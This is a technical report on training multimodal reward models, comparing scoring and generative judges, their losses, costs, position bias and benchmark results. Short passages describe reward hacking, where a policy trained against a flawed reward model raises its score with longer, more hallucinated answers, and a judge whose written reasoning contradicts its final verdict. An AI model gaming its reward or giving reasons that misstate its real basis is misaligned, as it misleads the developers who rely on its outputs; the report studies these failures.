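# Training generative reward models for images and text by multi-stage reinforcement learning

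## What a multimodal reward model is and what it is used for

A multimodal reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer, in tasks that involve images or video as well as text. It learns from records of human choices. For example, an annotator might see a photograph of a person in a hat, the request "Describe this image", and two descriptions, A and B, written by AI models. The annotator picks A and explains that B describes the blue hat as green. This example, including the sample reason, comes from the annotation form in *LPOI* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models from ranked answers.

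Researchers call such a record a preference pair. It contains one input, two candidate outputs, and a label marking the better output. The hat example is easy to judge because anyone with the photograph can check it, but many pairs are less clear. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reward models in stages, includes a pair about a brick building and the question "What protects this building from the people on the outside?" Both answers mention a barrier or fencing. Answer A adds that the barrier may indicate construction work. Answer B adds that a large number of people are gathering outside and that the structure is historic. A person could defend either choice. The trained reward model criticized A for speculating about construction, then a few lines later chose A for avoiding unnecessary assumptions.

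A label's meaning depends on the instructions given to annotators. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) told crowdworkers to put honesty first by choosing the answer with fewer hallucinations (statements the image does not support), and to weigh helpfulness only when neither answer contained any. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to score each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and then rank all the answers to a question.

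The annotation tool in *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) has a "No Preference" option, but a tie gives a reward model no winner to learn from. The MM-RLHF annotators therefore broke ties by hand. When all the answers were bad, they wrote a correct one, and when all were good, they introduced an error. Test sets often drop ties, as *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) does for three of its five sources of comparisons.

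### From a language model to a reward model

Most multimodal reward models are built from multimodal language models, which have three main parts. In LLaVA, the open model that Sun and colleagues built on, a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A projector, here a single linear layer, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors together with the question and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make a reward model, Sun and colleagues kept this network and added a layer that turns the last token's vector into a single number. Other reward models still write their verdict in words.

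Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. A developer supplies inputs paired with good answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. A person or another model has to write the answers, and the model learns only to imitate them, without comparing good answers with poor ones.

Reinforcement learning does without the model answer. The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and samples an output, and the output earns a reward, which is a number. The algorithm then makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less so. In the version that Sun and colleagues used, training maximises the average of

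reward(image, prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, that a larger β is safer but may be slower. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well.

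Reinforcement learning can also train the reward model itself. The judge is then the policy, its written verdict is the sampled output, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the human label. Most work on generated judgements uses this method, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several sampled verdicts on the same pair of responses.

### Four kinds of judging

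The unified judge that Wang and colleagues train handles four tasks. In image understanding, it receives an image, a question about the image and two written answers, and picks the better answer. Video understanding is the same, with a video in place of the image. In image generation, the judge receives a caption and two images a model made from it, and picks the image that fits the caption better. Video generation is the same, with two videos in place of the images.

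In generation tasks, the reward model judges pictures against a text prompt, whereas in the example of the building and its barrier it judges two texts against a photograph. One prompt in *MSRL* asks for a monk leading a lost soul past shattered statues, in the style of comic cover art. Two people can both understand this prompt and still disagree about which of two pictures is better.

The judge's written instructions reflect this. For images, they put fidelity to the caption first, then mention realism and overall visual quality. For video, they add consistency of motion. All four sets of instructions put harmlessness first when the input contains harmful content. They also warn against known biases towards the first candidate, longer answers, and visual complexity for its own sake, and they forbid ties.

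### What developers do with the verdicts

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists four uses of reward models: as a training signal, as a way to choose among several outputs, as a data filter, and as an evaluator.

The training signal is the reward in the formula above. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every sampled output, far more than people could supply by hand, so a reward model supplies them. Reward models are also used to train image generators. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes how ImageReward was trained on experts' choices between images and then used to tune a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator.

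Choosing among outputs, known as best-of-N, needs no further training of the model that writes the answers. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had three vision-language models write four answers to each question and used different reward models to pick one. Selection with the paper's own reward model raised InternVL2.5-8B's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 51.2 without selection to 61.4. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained much less, rising from 57.8 to 58.7, and its score fell to 56.8 and 54.9 when two competing reward models picked the answers.

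Filtering means keeping the examples that the reward model rates well and discarding the rest. The choice of reward model can rest on weak evidence. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested four reward models for curating images, using 500 sampled pairs in which people had rated one image above the other. The best model agreed with the human ratings on 46.6% of the pairs. Random guessing would agree on about 50%, though tied scores would count as misses here and may explain part of the shortfall. The paper then used a different model, UnifiedReward, partly because it needed less computation.

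Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers often use a model to grade them in evaluations. *Beyond Reward Scoring* uses one judge configuration for all its model-graded benchmarks, which at least applies the same grading to every system.

### Where no rule can check the answer

Some tasks need no reward model because a short program can check the answer. Wu, Gao and colleagues list several: code that must pass its tests, a mathematical answer that must match the key, and an object outline that must overlap the true outline by a set amount. Reinforcement learning against such a check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Other tasks, such as "Describe this image", have a vast number of good answers, and nobody can write a program that recognises them. These tasks use a reward model, which is trained to stand in for human preference.

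The policy learns which answers are good from the reward model's scores, so training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. The result is called reward hacking, in which the scores go up but the answers get no better.

Sun and colleagues built their reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, so it had the same weakness in connecting words to images and sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers. They also observed that models trained with a reward model tend to write longer answers, which contain more hallucinations. They therefore gave the reward model human-written captions of the image as extra evidence, and reduced the reward for length and for wrong answers to questions with known answers.

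Best-of-N passes on a reward model's errors in much the same way. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to rate human captions above a model's captions of the same images. Human and machine captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the scorer can learn any of these differences. It scored 36% on a standard benchmark, which is worse than chance. When it picked among a model's captions, it chose the more hallucinated ones in every setting they tested.

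### Why labels for images are scarce

Labelling images carefully by hand takes a long time. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues employed more than 50 annotators for two months, with eight experts checking the work. Questions that called for a long answer about an image took over eight minutes each on average, and the dataset has 9,575 of these, so they took well over 1,200 hours in total. They report that most earlier hand-labelled datasets held fewer than 10,000 examples, far fewer than exist for text.

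Using a model instead of people to annotate responses is cheaper but less reliable. One geometry question in MM-RLHF lacks the information needed to find the length of a side. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as annotator, ranked one of these wrong answers first. The human annotators noticed that the question had no solution. Human annotation is also imperfect, and Li and colleagues point out that multimodal annotations conflict with each other.

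The main datasets compare as follows.

| Built or used by | Preference pairs | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | 10,000, for $3,000 | Crowdworkers |
| Zhang and colleagues, MM-RLHF, 2025 | Over 120,000 | Human rankings |
| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Reward, 2025 | 200,000 | Existing public datasets |
| Zhang and colleagues, DT2IT-MRM, 2026 | 929,000 | GPT-5.2 scores, reworked human choices between images, filtered public datasets |
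| Wang and colleagues, text stage, 2026 | 400,000 | A text-only set of about a million |
| Wang and colleagues, multimodal stage, 2026 | About 20,000 | Existing image and video datasets |

The table shows that multimodal pairs are not rare if a developer will accept labels from a model, and the 20,000 that Wang and colleagues used were a sample from larger sources. Trustworthy labels are in short supply. In the *DT2IT-MRM* experiments, for example, a reward model trained on the initial 470,000 pairs reached 79.4% accuracy across three benchmarks. Adding five public datasets without cleaning them doubled the data but cut accuracy to 75.5%. Cleaning the same datasets before adding them raised accuracy to 80.5%.

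Researchers can also build training pairs without asking anyone for a preference. Li and colleagues changed one fact in each web caption, such as the colour of a fence, and trained a small scoring layer to rate the original higher. They used human preference labels only to choose which layer of the underlying model to read. Training on 15,000 of these pairs produced a better scorer than training on 15,000 pairs from an established model-labelled set.

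### The claim

Wang and colleagues propose another way to deal with the shortage. In their view, the field has moved from discriminative reward models, which output a score, to generative ones, which write out a judgement. Reinforcement learning improves the written judgements but needs labels. So they train the reward model first on 400,000 text pairs, then on about 20,000 pairs with captions in place of the images and videos, and finally on those pairs with the actual images and videos. They argue that most of the ability to judge carries over from text, which would let a developer improve a reward model for images by adding text data.

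On VL-RewardBench, a test of 1,247 preference pairs about images, their 8-billion-parameter judge averages 75.9% over the task categories. A generative judge on the same base model, trained only on the multimodal pairs, gets 66.6%. This large gain supports the staged training, but the supposed move away from scores is less convincing. *DT2IT-MRM*, from the same year, presents a model that outputs only a score and reaches 77.0% by the same average. The two models differ in their base model and training data, so the narrow gap does not show that scoring is better, but it does show that scoring models are still competitive.

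## Choosing how the reward model gives its verdict

A reward model built from a multimodal language model can score each answer, either directly or after writing a critique. It can also name the better of two answers with a single token, with or without writing an explanation first. The developer's choice among these forms determines the training loss and the compute needed for each verdict.

Names for these forms vary. This report uses "critic-based" for a model that writes a critique and then gives a score. Wu's survey calls such a model "semi-scalar", and another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), calls it a generative reward model with scalar outputs.

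### A score for each answer

A discriminative reward model reads the input and one answer, and outputs one number. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built such a model, IXC-2.5-Reward, from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. They replaced the final linear layer, which normally turns the model's internal vectors into next-token probabilities, with a score head. The score head averages the vectors of all the tokens and maps the average to a single score. They froze the vision encoder and projector because these already linked images to text, and trained only the language model and the score head.

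The training data contains choices between answers, with no scores attached. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects the two. It sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the human choice:

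loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a model gives the accurate description of the hat photograph a score of 1.2 and the description with the wrong colour a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the preference probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other description, its probability would be only 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to widen the gap in the first case and reverse it in the second.

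The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The loss also never compares answers to different questions, so a score of 1.2 may mean something different for a chart question than for a casual chat. Zang and colleagues found that average scores differed between kinds of task. *CE-RM* (2026), a paper on generative reward models for text, lists weak calibration and poor generalization across prompts among the known faults of discriminative models.

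A scoring model can also learn a shortcut, such as preferring longer answers. To discourage this, Zang and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. When they left those pairs in, the chat model they trained with the reward model scored higher on benchmarks. They attributed this to the benchmarks' graders, which were language models biased towards long answers.

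The design of the score head also affects accuracy. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested heads of one to five layers. A single linear layer reached 70.3% on VL-RewardBench, averaged over task categories. Two layers with a smooth non-linear function called SiLU reached 75.6%, while deeper heads scored between 68.6% and 72.7%.

### A critique, then a score

Zhang and colleagues trained MM-RLHF-Reward, a critic-based model, on the MM-RLHF data. It keeps the language model's output layer and adds a scoring layer beside it. The model reads the input and one answer, then writes a critique of that answer. The scoring layer computes a score from the input, the answer and the critique.

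Training adds two losses. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the critique, which falls as the model gives higher probability to each token of a reference critique. The other is the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores. During training, the scoring layer takes the reference critiques as input, because the model's own early critiques are too noisy to learn from. After training, it uses the critiques the model writes.

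The annotators wrote accurate but short notes, which GPT-4o expanded into the reference critiques under instructions not to add speculation. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy strictly, as the share of questions on which the model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Training on scores alone gave about 50%. They report that accuracy improved by 5% when the model first learned the original notes, and by 17% when it first learned the expanded ones.

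Strict accuracy rose to about 90% when the scoring layer received human notes at test time instead of the model's own critiques. The scoring layer can evidently use a good critique, but this figure overstates how well the method works, because the annotators who wrote the notes also ranked the answers, and a note can reveal the ranking. The test also used only 170 pairs, from the same dataset as the training data.

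### One token for the better answer

A generative reward model has no scoring layer. In its simplest form, it reads the instructions, the input and both answers as one sequence, and outputs a label such as "A" or "B". The reward model in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a vision-language model from ByteDance, works this way and outputs only "1" or "2". The label-token loss is

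loss = −log P(correct label | instructions, input, answer A, answer B).

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, a paper on reward models for text, show how close this is to the Bradley-Terry loss. The output layer gives each possible token a raw value called a logit. Call the logits of the two labels Z(A) and Z(B). If only these two tokens are possible, then

P("A") = e^Z(A) / (e^Z(A) + e^Z(B)) = σ(Z(A) − Z(B)).

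Now let y be 1 when people preferred A and 0 when they preferred B. The label-token loss becomes

loss = −[y log P("A") + (1 − y) log(1 − P("A"))],

which is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two classes. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, with scores in place of logits. Logits of 1.2 and 0.4 again give a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. In practice the output layer spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, so training also has to teach the model to output nothing but a label.

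However, a discriminative model computes r(A) without using answer B, whereas both logits in a generative judge depend on both answers. The judge can therefore compare the two descriptions of the hat directly and use the colour in one to check the other. It also keeps the output layer it learned in pretraining, while a score head must be trained from scratch.

The algebra also explains label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues use in *GRAM* to stop the judge from becoming overconfident. Smoothing moves a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong label, so the loss becomes −log σ(d) + εd, where d is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one. With ε = 0.1 and d = 0.8, smoothing raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.45. At this ε, the loss is lowest when the judge gives the correct label a probability of 90%, so training no longer pushes the two logits endlessly apart.

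### A rationale before the label

In the last form, the judge writes its reasoning first and then gives the label. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained text judges both with and without this step. When example rationales are available, the loss is the sum of two terms:

loss = −log P(rationale | input, both answers) − log P(correct label | input, both answers, rationale).

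In one example, the request was "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A was "Dolphin and shark", and answer B listed sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge wrote several paragraphs praising the detail in B and chose it. The trained judge noted that B named three species instead of the two requested, and chose A.

Preference datasets rarely come with rationales, so Mahan and colleagues had the judge write its own. They first kept only the rationales that led to the correct label and trained the judge to imitate them. This gave 67.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, about the same as the untrained judge's 67.75%. They then also used the failed rationales, training the judge to make successful ones more probable than failed ones, and accuracy rose to 73.9%.

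R1-Reward, from Zhang and colleagues, is a multimodal judge of this kind, trained by reinforcement learning. It reads a question and two responses, writes its reasoning in a marked-off section, and ends with "1" or "2".

| Form | Reads | Outputs | Training loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Input and one answer | A score | Bradley-Terry | IXC-2.5-Reward |
| Critic-based | Input and one answer | A critique, then a score | Next-token loss on the critique plus Bradley-Terry | MM-RLHF-Reward |
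| Generative, bare label | Input and both answers | A label | Label-token loss | Seed1.5-VL's reward model |
| Generative, with rationale | Input and both answers | A rationale, then a label | Next-token loss on both, or reinforcement learning | R1-Reward |

### From image scorers to reasoning judges

The early reward models for images gave scores. Wu describes two from 2023: ImageReward and HPS, a binary classifier that rates generated images. Sun and colleagues' 2023 reward model for answers about images also output a number.

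*LLaVA-Critic* (2024) instead trained open vision-language models to give scores and rankings as text. Averaged over 14 test subsets, its 7-billion-parameter version picked the better answer in 68.9% of pairs without ties, compared with 55.0% for the model it started from. At 72 billion parameters the gain was much smaller, from 70.1% to 71.5%. Larger models may already judge fairly well without special training.

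Researchers working on text made a similar change. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (*Generative Verifiers*, August 2024) trained models to check solutions to mathematics and word-manipulation problems. The model reads one solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score. In October, Mahan and colleagues applied text generation to pairwise human preferences and named images as future work.

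Reasoning judges for images followed in 2025. R1-Reward appeared in May, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also lists UnifiedReward-Think, which learned by reinforcement learning across several vision tasks. The move away from scores that Wang and colleagues describe in *MSRL* was incomplete. IXC-2.5-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward, which both output a final score, came out early that year. Zhang and colleagues then compared the forms of reward model in *BaseReward* and chose to develop the scoring model.

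### Do the reasons for the change hold up?

**Pretrained knowledge.** A model that keeps its output layer can judge before any preference training. Mahan and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without further training. It chose correctly in 52.25% of pairs when it gave only a label, little better than chance, and in 67.75% when it reasoned first. Trained scoring models reached about 73% to 74% on the same data, so pretraining helps a judge but does not replace preference labels.

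The stronger argument for a generative judge is that it may generalize better to data unlike its training set. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues trained both forms on the same text preferences. The scoring model did better than the generative judge on held-out pairs from that dataset but worse on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. They call this result preliminary. They suggest that a scoring model overfits more easily because its task is simpler, but the comparison does not test that explanation.

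Mahan and colleagues found a wider gap after training on mathematics, code and logic. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the scoring model did worse than chance, the bare-label judge got 70.8%, and their best judge with rationales got 87.2%. An untrained judge that reasoned first got 76.6%, beating the bare-label judge, so keeping the output layer was not enough to protect the bare-label judge. These are all text results. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues say they believe that generative judges owe their advantage on safety and coding mainly to pretrained knowledge, and that more training data on those subjects could let a scoring model catch up, but they report no experiment to support this.

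**Readable reasons.** Only reward models that write out their reasons have this advantage, since a bare label explains no more than a score does. *Generative Verifiers* describes a word problem in which a man replaces cable television with three streaming services. Two of them cost $10 each, but the proposed solution counts $10 for both together. A scoring model gave this wrong solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier gave it 0.0015, and its rationale identified the exact line with the mistake.

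A developer can use such a rationale to find out why a judge gave a wrong verdict, but the rationale may not be the real basis for that verdict. During training, Zhang and colleagues often saw R1-Reward's reasoning support one answer while its final label was for the other.

**Instructions in the prompt.** A generative judge takes its criteria as text in the prompt, so a developer can change them without adding a new layer. The judge in *MSRL* uses one set of weights for four tasks, with a different template for each. A single score head can also handle several kinds of input, as the one in IXC-2.5-Reward does for text, images and video.

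It is harder to show that a trained judge will follow new criteria. Mahan and colleagues based their prompts on one standard evaluation prompt, so their results do not show whether it will. The starting model also matters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences for text, reports a failed attempt to train a generative judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The method worked only with a related model that already reasoned before answering. The same project trained scoring models from the Llama model without this difficulty.

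A scoring model gives the same number each time it reads the same answer, but with a judge that samples rationales, a developer can use more computation per verdict by sampling many and taking a majority vote. With 32 votes, the accuracy of Mahan and colleagues' judges rose by 1.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the training data and the test.

A second example in *Generative Verifiers* shows why voting helps. A solution to an algebra problem contains a mistake in one line, and one of the verifier's rationales catches it. But the average probability of "Yes" over the sampled rationales was 0.438, so many of the others must have missed it. However, MM-RLHF-Reward gained little from voting when Zhang and colleagues sampled several critiques.

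*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) provides some support for using rationales when judging creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering beat judges that gave only an answer at every model size. But the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by supervised fine-tuning, so the training method may explain some of the difference. The labels treated as correct also came from another model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs.

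The training method seems to matter a great deal. Among reasoning judges in the same work, the untrained model scored 60.0%. Training it to imitate its own successful rationales brought the score to 60.7%, imitating a larger model's rationales to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning to 83.2%. These scores and Mahan and colleagues' failed first attempt suggest that a rationale adds little until training rewards the verdict it leads to.

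### What each verdict costs

Suppose a developer wants to rank eight answers to one question. A discriminative model makes eight passes, one per answer, and the scores are then sorted. A pairwise judge that compares every answer with every other makes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 judgements, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders. With 20 answers, the discriminative model makes 20 passes and the pairwise judge makes 190 judgements, or 380 in both orders.

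Rationales multiply the computation needed because a language model writes one token at a time. Assuming 300 tokens per rationale, 56 judgements with one rationale each take 16,800 tokens. Taking 32 votes on every judgement would require 1,792 rationales. A bare-label judge avoids most of this computation because each judgement takes one token.

Developers can also make fewer comparisons. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), which uses a reward model to choose among generated texts, calls a pairwise model m − 1 times for m candidates, or seven times for eight answers. Seven comparisons can find a winner if each loser drops out, but this method leaves the other answers only partly ranked, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Developers can instead compare each answer with the same reference answer in both orders, which takes 16 passes for eight answers.

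Zhang and colleagues built *BaseReward* as a scoring model partly because such models are simpler and take less compute to run during reinforcement learning.

### Verdicts that depend on order

A pairwise judge reads two answers in sequence, and their order can change its verdict, which cannot happen with a discriminative model that scores each answer separately. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for the look of videos, reports that swapping the two videos changed the preference of UniRM, a general-purpose pairwise reward model, on 10.44% of pairs in one benchmark and 29.89% in another.

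The second figure limits accuracy, because when a verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. Even if UniRM judged all the remaining pairs correctly, its accuracy averaged over both orders would be only about 85%.

Position bias can favour either the first or the second response. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which trains a judge of creative writing, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the paper's own judge favoured the second after its initial fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning brought that judge's average close to an even split, but the balance varied between training batches until the developers added a correction for position. An even split doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge can choose each position half the time and still change its verdict on many pairs when the responses are swapped.

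*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) traces the bias to the pretrained weights that the judge starts from, and adds a penalty in training for verdicts that change with the order. A simpler remedy is to run both orders and combine the results, as Seed1.5-VL's developers do. Wang and colleagues, in *GRAM*, score a new answer against a reference by averaging two probabilities:

score = [P("A") with the new answer first + P("B") with the new answer second] / 2.

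If the judge gives the first position a probability of 0.9 whatever the answers contain, the two terms are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is their average, 0.5. Averaging cancels the bias but takes twice the compute. It cannot recover a preference that the judge never detected, so this pair ends in a tie.

### Verdicts that go in circles

Scores always produce a consistent ranking. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Separate pairwise verdicts may not, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Counting wins leaves these three answers tied with one each, so a developer who needs a single best answer has to use another rule to choose it.

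Mahan and colleagues present it as a strength that their judge models the preference between two answers directly, without assuming that each answer has a fixed value. They argue that this could help represent people with conflicting views, which a single score cannot do. Three groups with different priorities can produce majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when every person is consistent. But such a cycle can also result from error, and the accuracy figures in *Generative Reward Models* cannot be used to distinguish the two because they are calculated from separate pairs.

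### Judging one answer or two

Wu distinguishes pointwise scoring, which rates each answer independently, from pairwise scoring, which compares two answers. The choice between them is separate from whether the model outputs a number or text. IXC-2.5-Reward learns from pairs but scores answers one at a time. The verifier that outputs "Yes" or "No" and the judge in *CE-RM* are both generative and pointwise.

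Pointwise judging suits questions whose answer does not depend on the alternatives, such as whether a solution is correct or whether a training example is bad enough to filter out. Zang and colleagues found that training examples with low scores from IXC-2.5-Reward often had hallucinations, empty answers, or text that did not match the image. The same Bradley-Terry score can mean different things for different kinds of question, so a developer who filters by score may need a separate cut-off for each kind.

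Pairwise judging suits questions of degree. Few people could say whether a picture of a monk among broken statues deserves a 6 or a 7, but many could choose between two such pictures. Pairwise judging also fits the available data, because most preference datasets record which of two answers won. As *CE-RM* points out, a program can easily check a pairwise verdict against that label. A judge that scores a single picture out of 10 is harder to train by reinforcement learning because these datasets have no matching label for its score.

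Some systems combine the two by comparing answers but giving the policy a single number for each. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes a reward model that compares each new answer during reinforcement learning with a reference, which is either a known correct answer or the best of several earlier attempts. The reward is the probability that the new answer wins, so the same answer gets a lower reward when the reference is stronger.

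## Scores and generated judgements compared on the same data

Wang and colleagues say in *MSRL* that the field has moved to generative reward models, but *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, from the same year, describes reward models that output a score as the standard design for vision and language.

We cannot tell from published accuracy figures whether discriminative or generative reward models are better, because the models also differ in training data and in backbone, the pretrained model a developer starts from. Zhang and colleagues report average accuracies of 75.2% for BaseReward and 80.5% for DT2IT-MRM over the same three benchmarks, although both models are discriminative. A fair comparison has to train both kinds of model from the same backbone on the same preference pairs, and few papers do this.

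The tests below mostly use two benchmarks. VL-RewardBench covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 released pairs and also covers knowledge, safety and coding. Scores are averages over categories unless labelled "overall", which means accuracy over all pairs.

### Little difference on 20,000 pairs

For *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative and a generative baseline from InternVL3.5, an open vision-language model, at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both baselines made one pass through the same set of about 20,000 labelled pairs, which covered images and video, with the same learning rate and batch size. Wang and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from other settings. The pairs came without rationales, so the generative baseline learned only to name the winner. The comparison is therefore a good test of scoring against generating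 a judgement, without written reasoning or reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy (%) | 4B, score | 4B, label | 8B, score | 8B, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 61.2 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.2 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| GenAI-Bench, generated images | 69.0 | 62.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |
| ShareGPTVideo, answers about video | 72.2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| GenAI-Bench, generated video | 76.4 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 68.3 |
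| VideoGen-RewardBench, generated video | 73.2 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 78.2 |

The discriminative model scores higher on all six tests at 4 billion parameters, but the generative one scores higher on four of them at 8 billion. Most of the gaps are small. On VL-RewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs, chance alone can move a score near 65% by about 2.6 points in either direction, which is more than the gap between the models at either size.

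The generative form may gain more from a larger backbone, but two sizes are too few to establish that. The results also vary for reasons unrelated to the form. On generated video from GenAI-Bench, both baselines got worse when the backbone doubled in size, the discriminative one by 6.1 points and the generative one by 7.6. Changes that large make it hard to draw conclusions from a gap of one or two points.

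### Twenty points apart on the same 200,000 pairs

*R1-Reward* reports a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues trained several models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench. Their discriminative model got 56.4% overall and a critic-based model got 60.8%. A judge trained only to imitate rationales written by GPT-4o reached 64.8%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 71.9%, which is 15.5 points above the discriminative model.

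A few months later, nearly the same experiment produced a very different result. For *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained a discriminative model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the R1-Reward dataset. It scored 76.5% overall on VL-RewardBench, 20 points higher than the earlier discriminative model and 4.6 points higher than R1-Reward. Yi-Fan Zhang is first author of both papers.

The choice of metric does not explain the gap, since both figures are accuracy over all pairs. The scoring head is a more plausible suspect, but both papers describe one with two layers. Zhang and colleagues' full results for different heads show how much this choice matters:

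| Scoring head | VL-RewardBench, overall (%) | Hallucination category (%) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 71.2 | 67.4 | 71.1 |
| 2 layers, no activation | 71.7 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 2 layers, tanh | 74.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 63.4 | 73.9 |
| 5 layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 73.2 | 73.9 |

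Two linear layers with no activation (a non-linear function such as SiLU) between them are equivalent to one, so it makes sense that the first two rows are close. Adding tanh or SiLU helps, mostly on hallucination. But even the worst head in the table scores 12.7 points above the discriminative baseline in *R1-Reward*, so a poor choice of activation cannot explain the whole gap.

Both papers also trained a critic-based model on these pairs, with critiques from GPT-4o. Averaged over categories, the critic-based model scored 60.9% in *R1-Reward* and 62.8% in *BaseReward*, while the discriminative model scored 53.8% and 75.6%. The critic-based scores differ by about 2 points and the discriminative scores by more than 20. A fault in the data or the test would probably have affected both kinds of model, so this suggests that something went wrong in the earlier discriminative run.

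The most likely cause of the discriminative baseline's low score is its training settings. Zhang and colleagues give a learning rate of 1e-5 for the supervised training of R1-Reward, but none for the baseline. When they later trained the final BaseReward model, they tried four learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-5 and chose 3e-6. If the earlier baseline used the same rate as R1-Reward, its rate was about three times the one that later worked best. This is a guess, but the low score looks like a training failure. The 8-billion-parameter discriminative baseline in *MSRL* reached 64.3% with a tenth of the data, though from a different backbone.

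The reported overall score of 56.4% is also not quite consistent with the baseline's category scores, which were 56.7% on general questions, 56.0% on hallucination and 48.7% on reasoning. Reasoning would have to make up less than 4% of the pairs to give that overall score, but the results in *BaseReward* imply about a quarter. The correct figure is probably nearer 54.5%. The two-point difference matters little here, but it is another reason not to rely on this baseline.

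### The full comparison in *BaseReward*

Zhang and colleagues compared six models using the same 200,000 pairs and the same backbone:

| Model | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | Safety (%) | Coding (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) | Mean of the two benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 64.5 | 42.9 | 49.3 | 75.6 | 70.0 |
| Critic-based | 63.9 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| Bare label, untrained | 64.4 | 77.6 | 59.6 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
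| Bare label, trained | 69.3 | 75.3 | 55.5 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Rationale, imitation only | 72.5 | 95.7 | 57.4 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Rationale, reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 82.2 | 99.6 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 76.8 |

The last column, headed "Overall" in the original, is the plain average of the two benchmark scores, so VL-RewardBench counts as much as Multimodal RewardBench despite having about a quarter as many pairs. R1-Reward's 6.8-point lead in this column is the average of a 4.2-point deficit on one benchmark and a 17.7-point lead on the other. The original gives 60.4 for the critic-based model, which does not match that model's two benchmark scores, so the table here has the corrected value.

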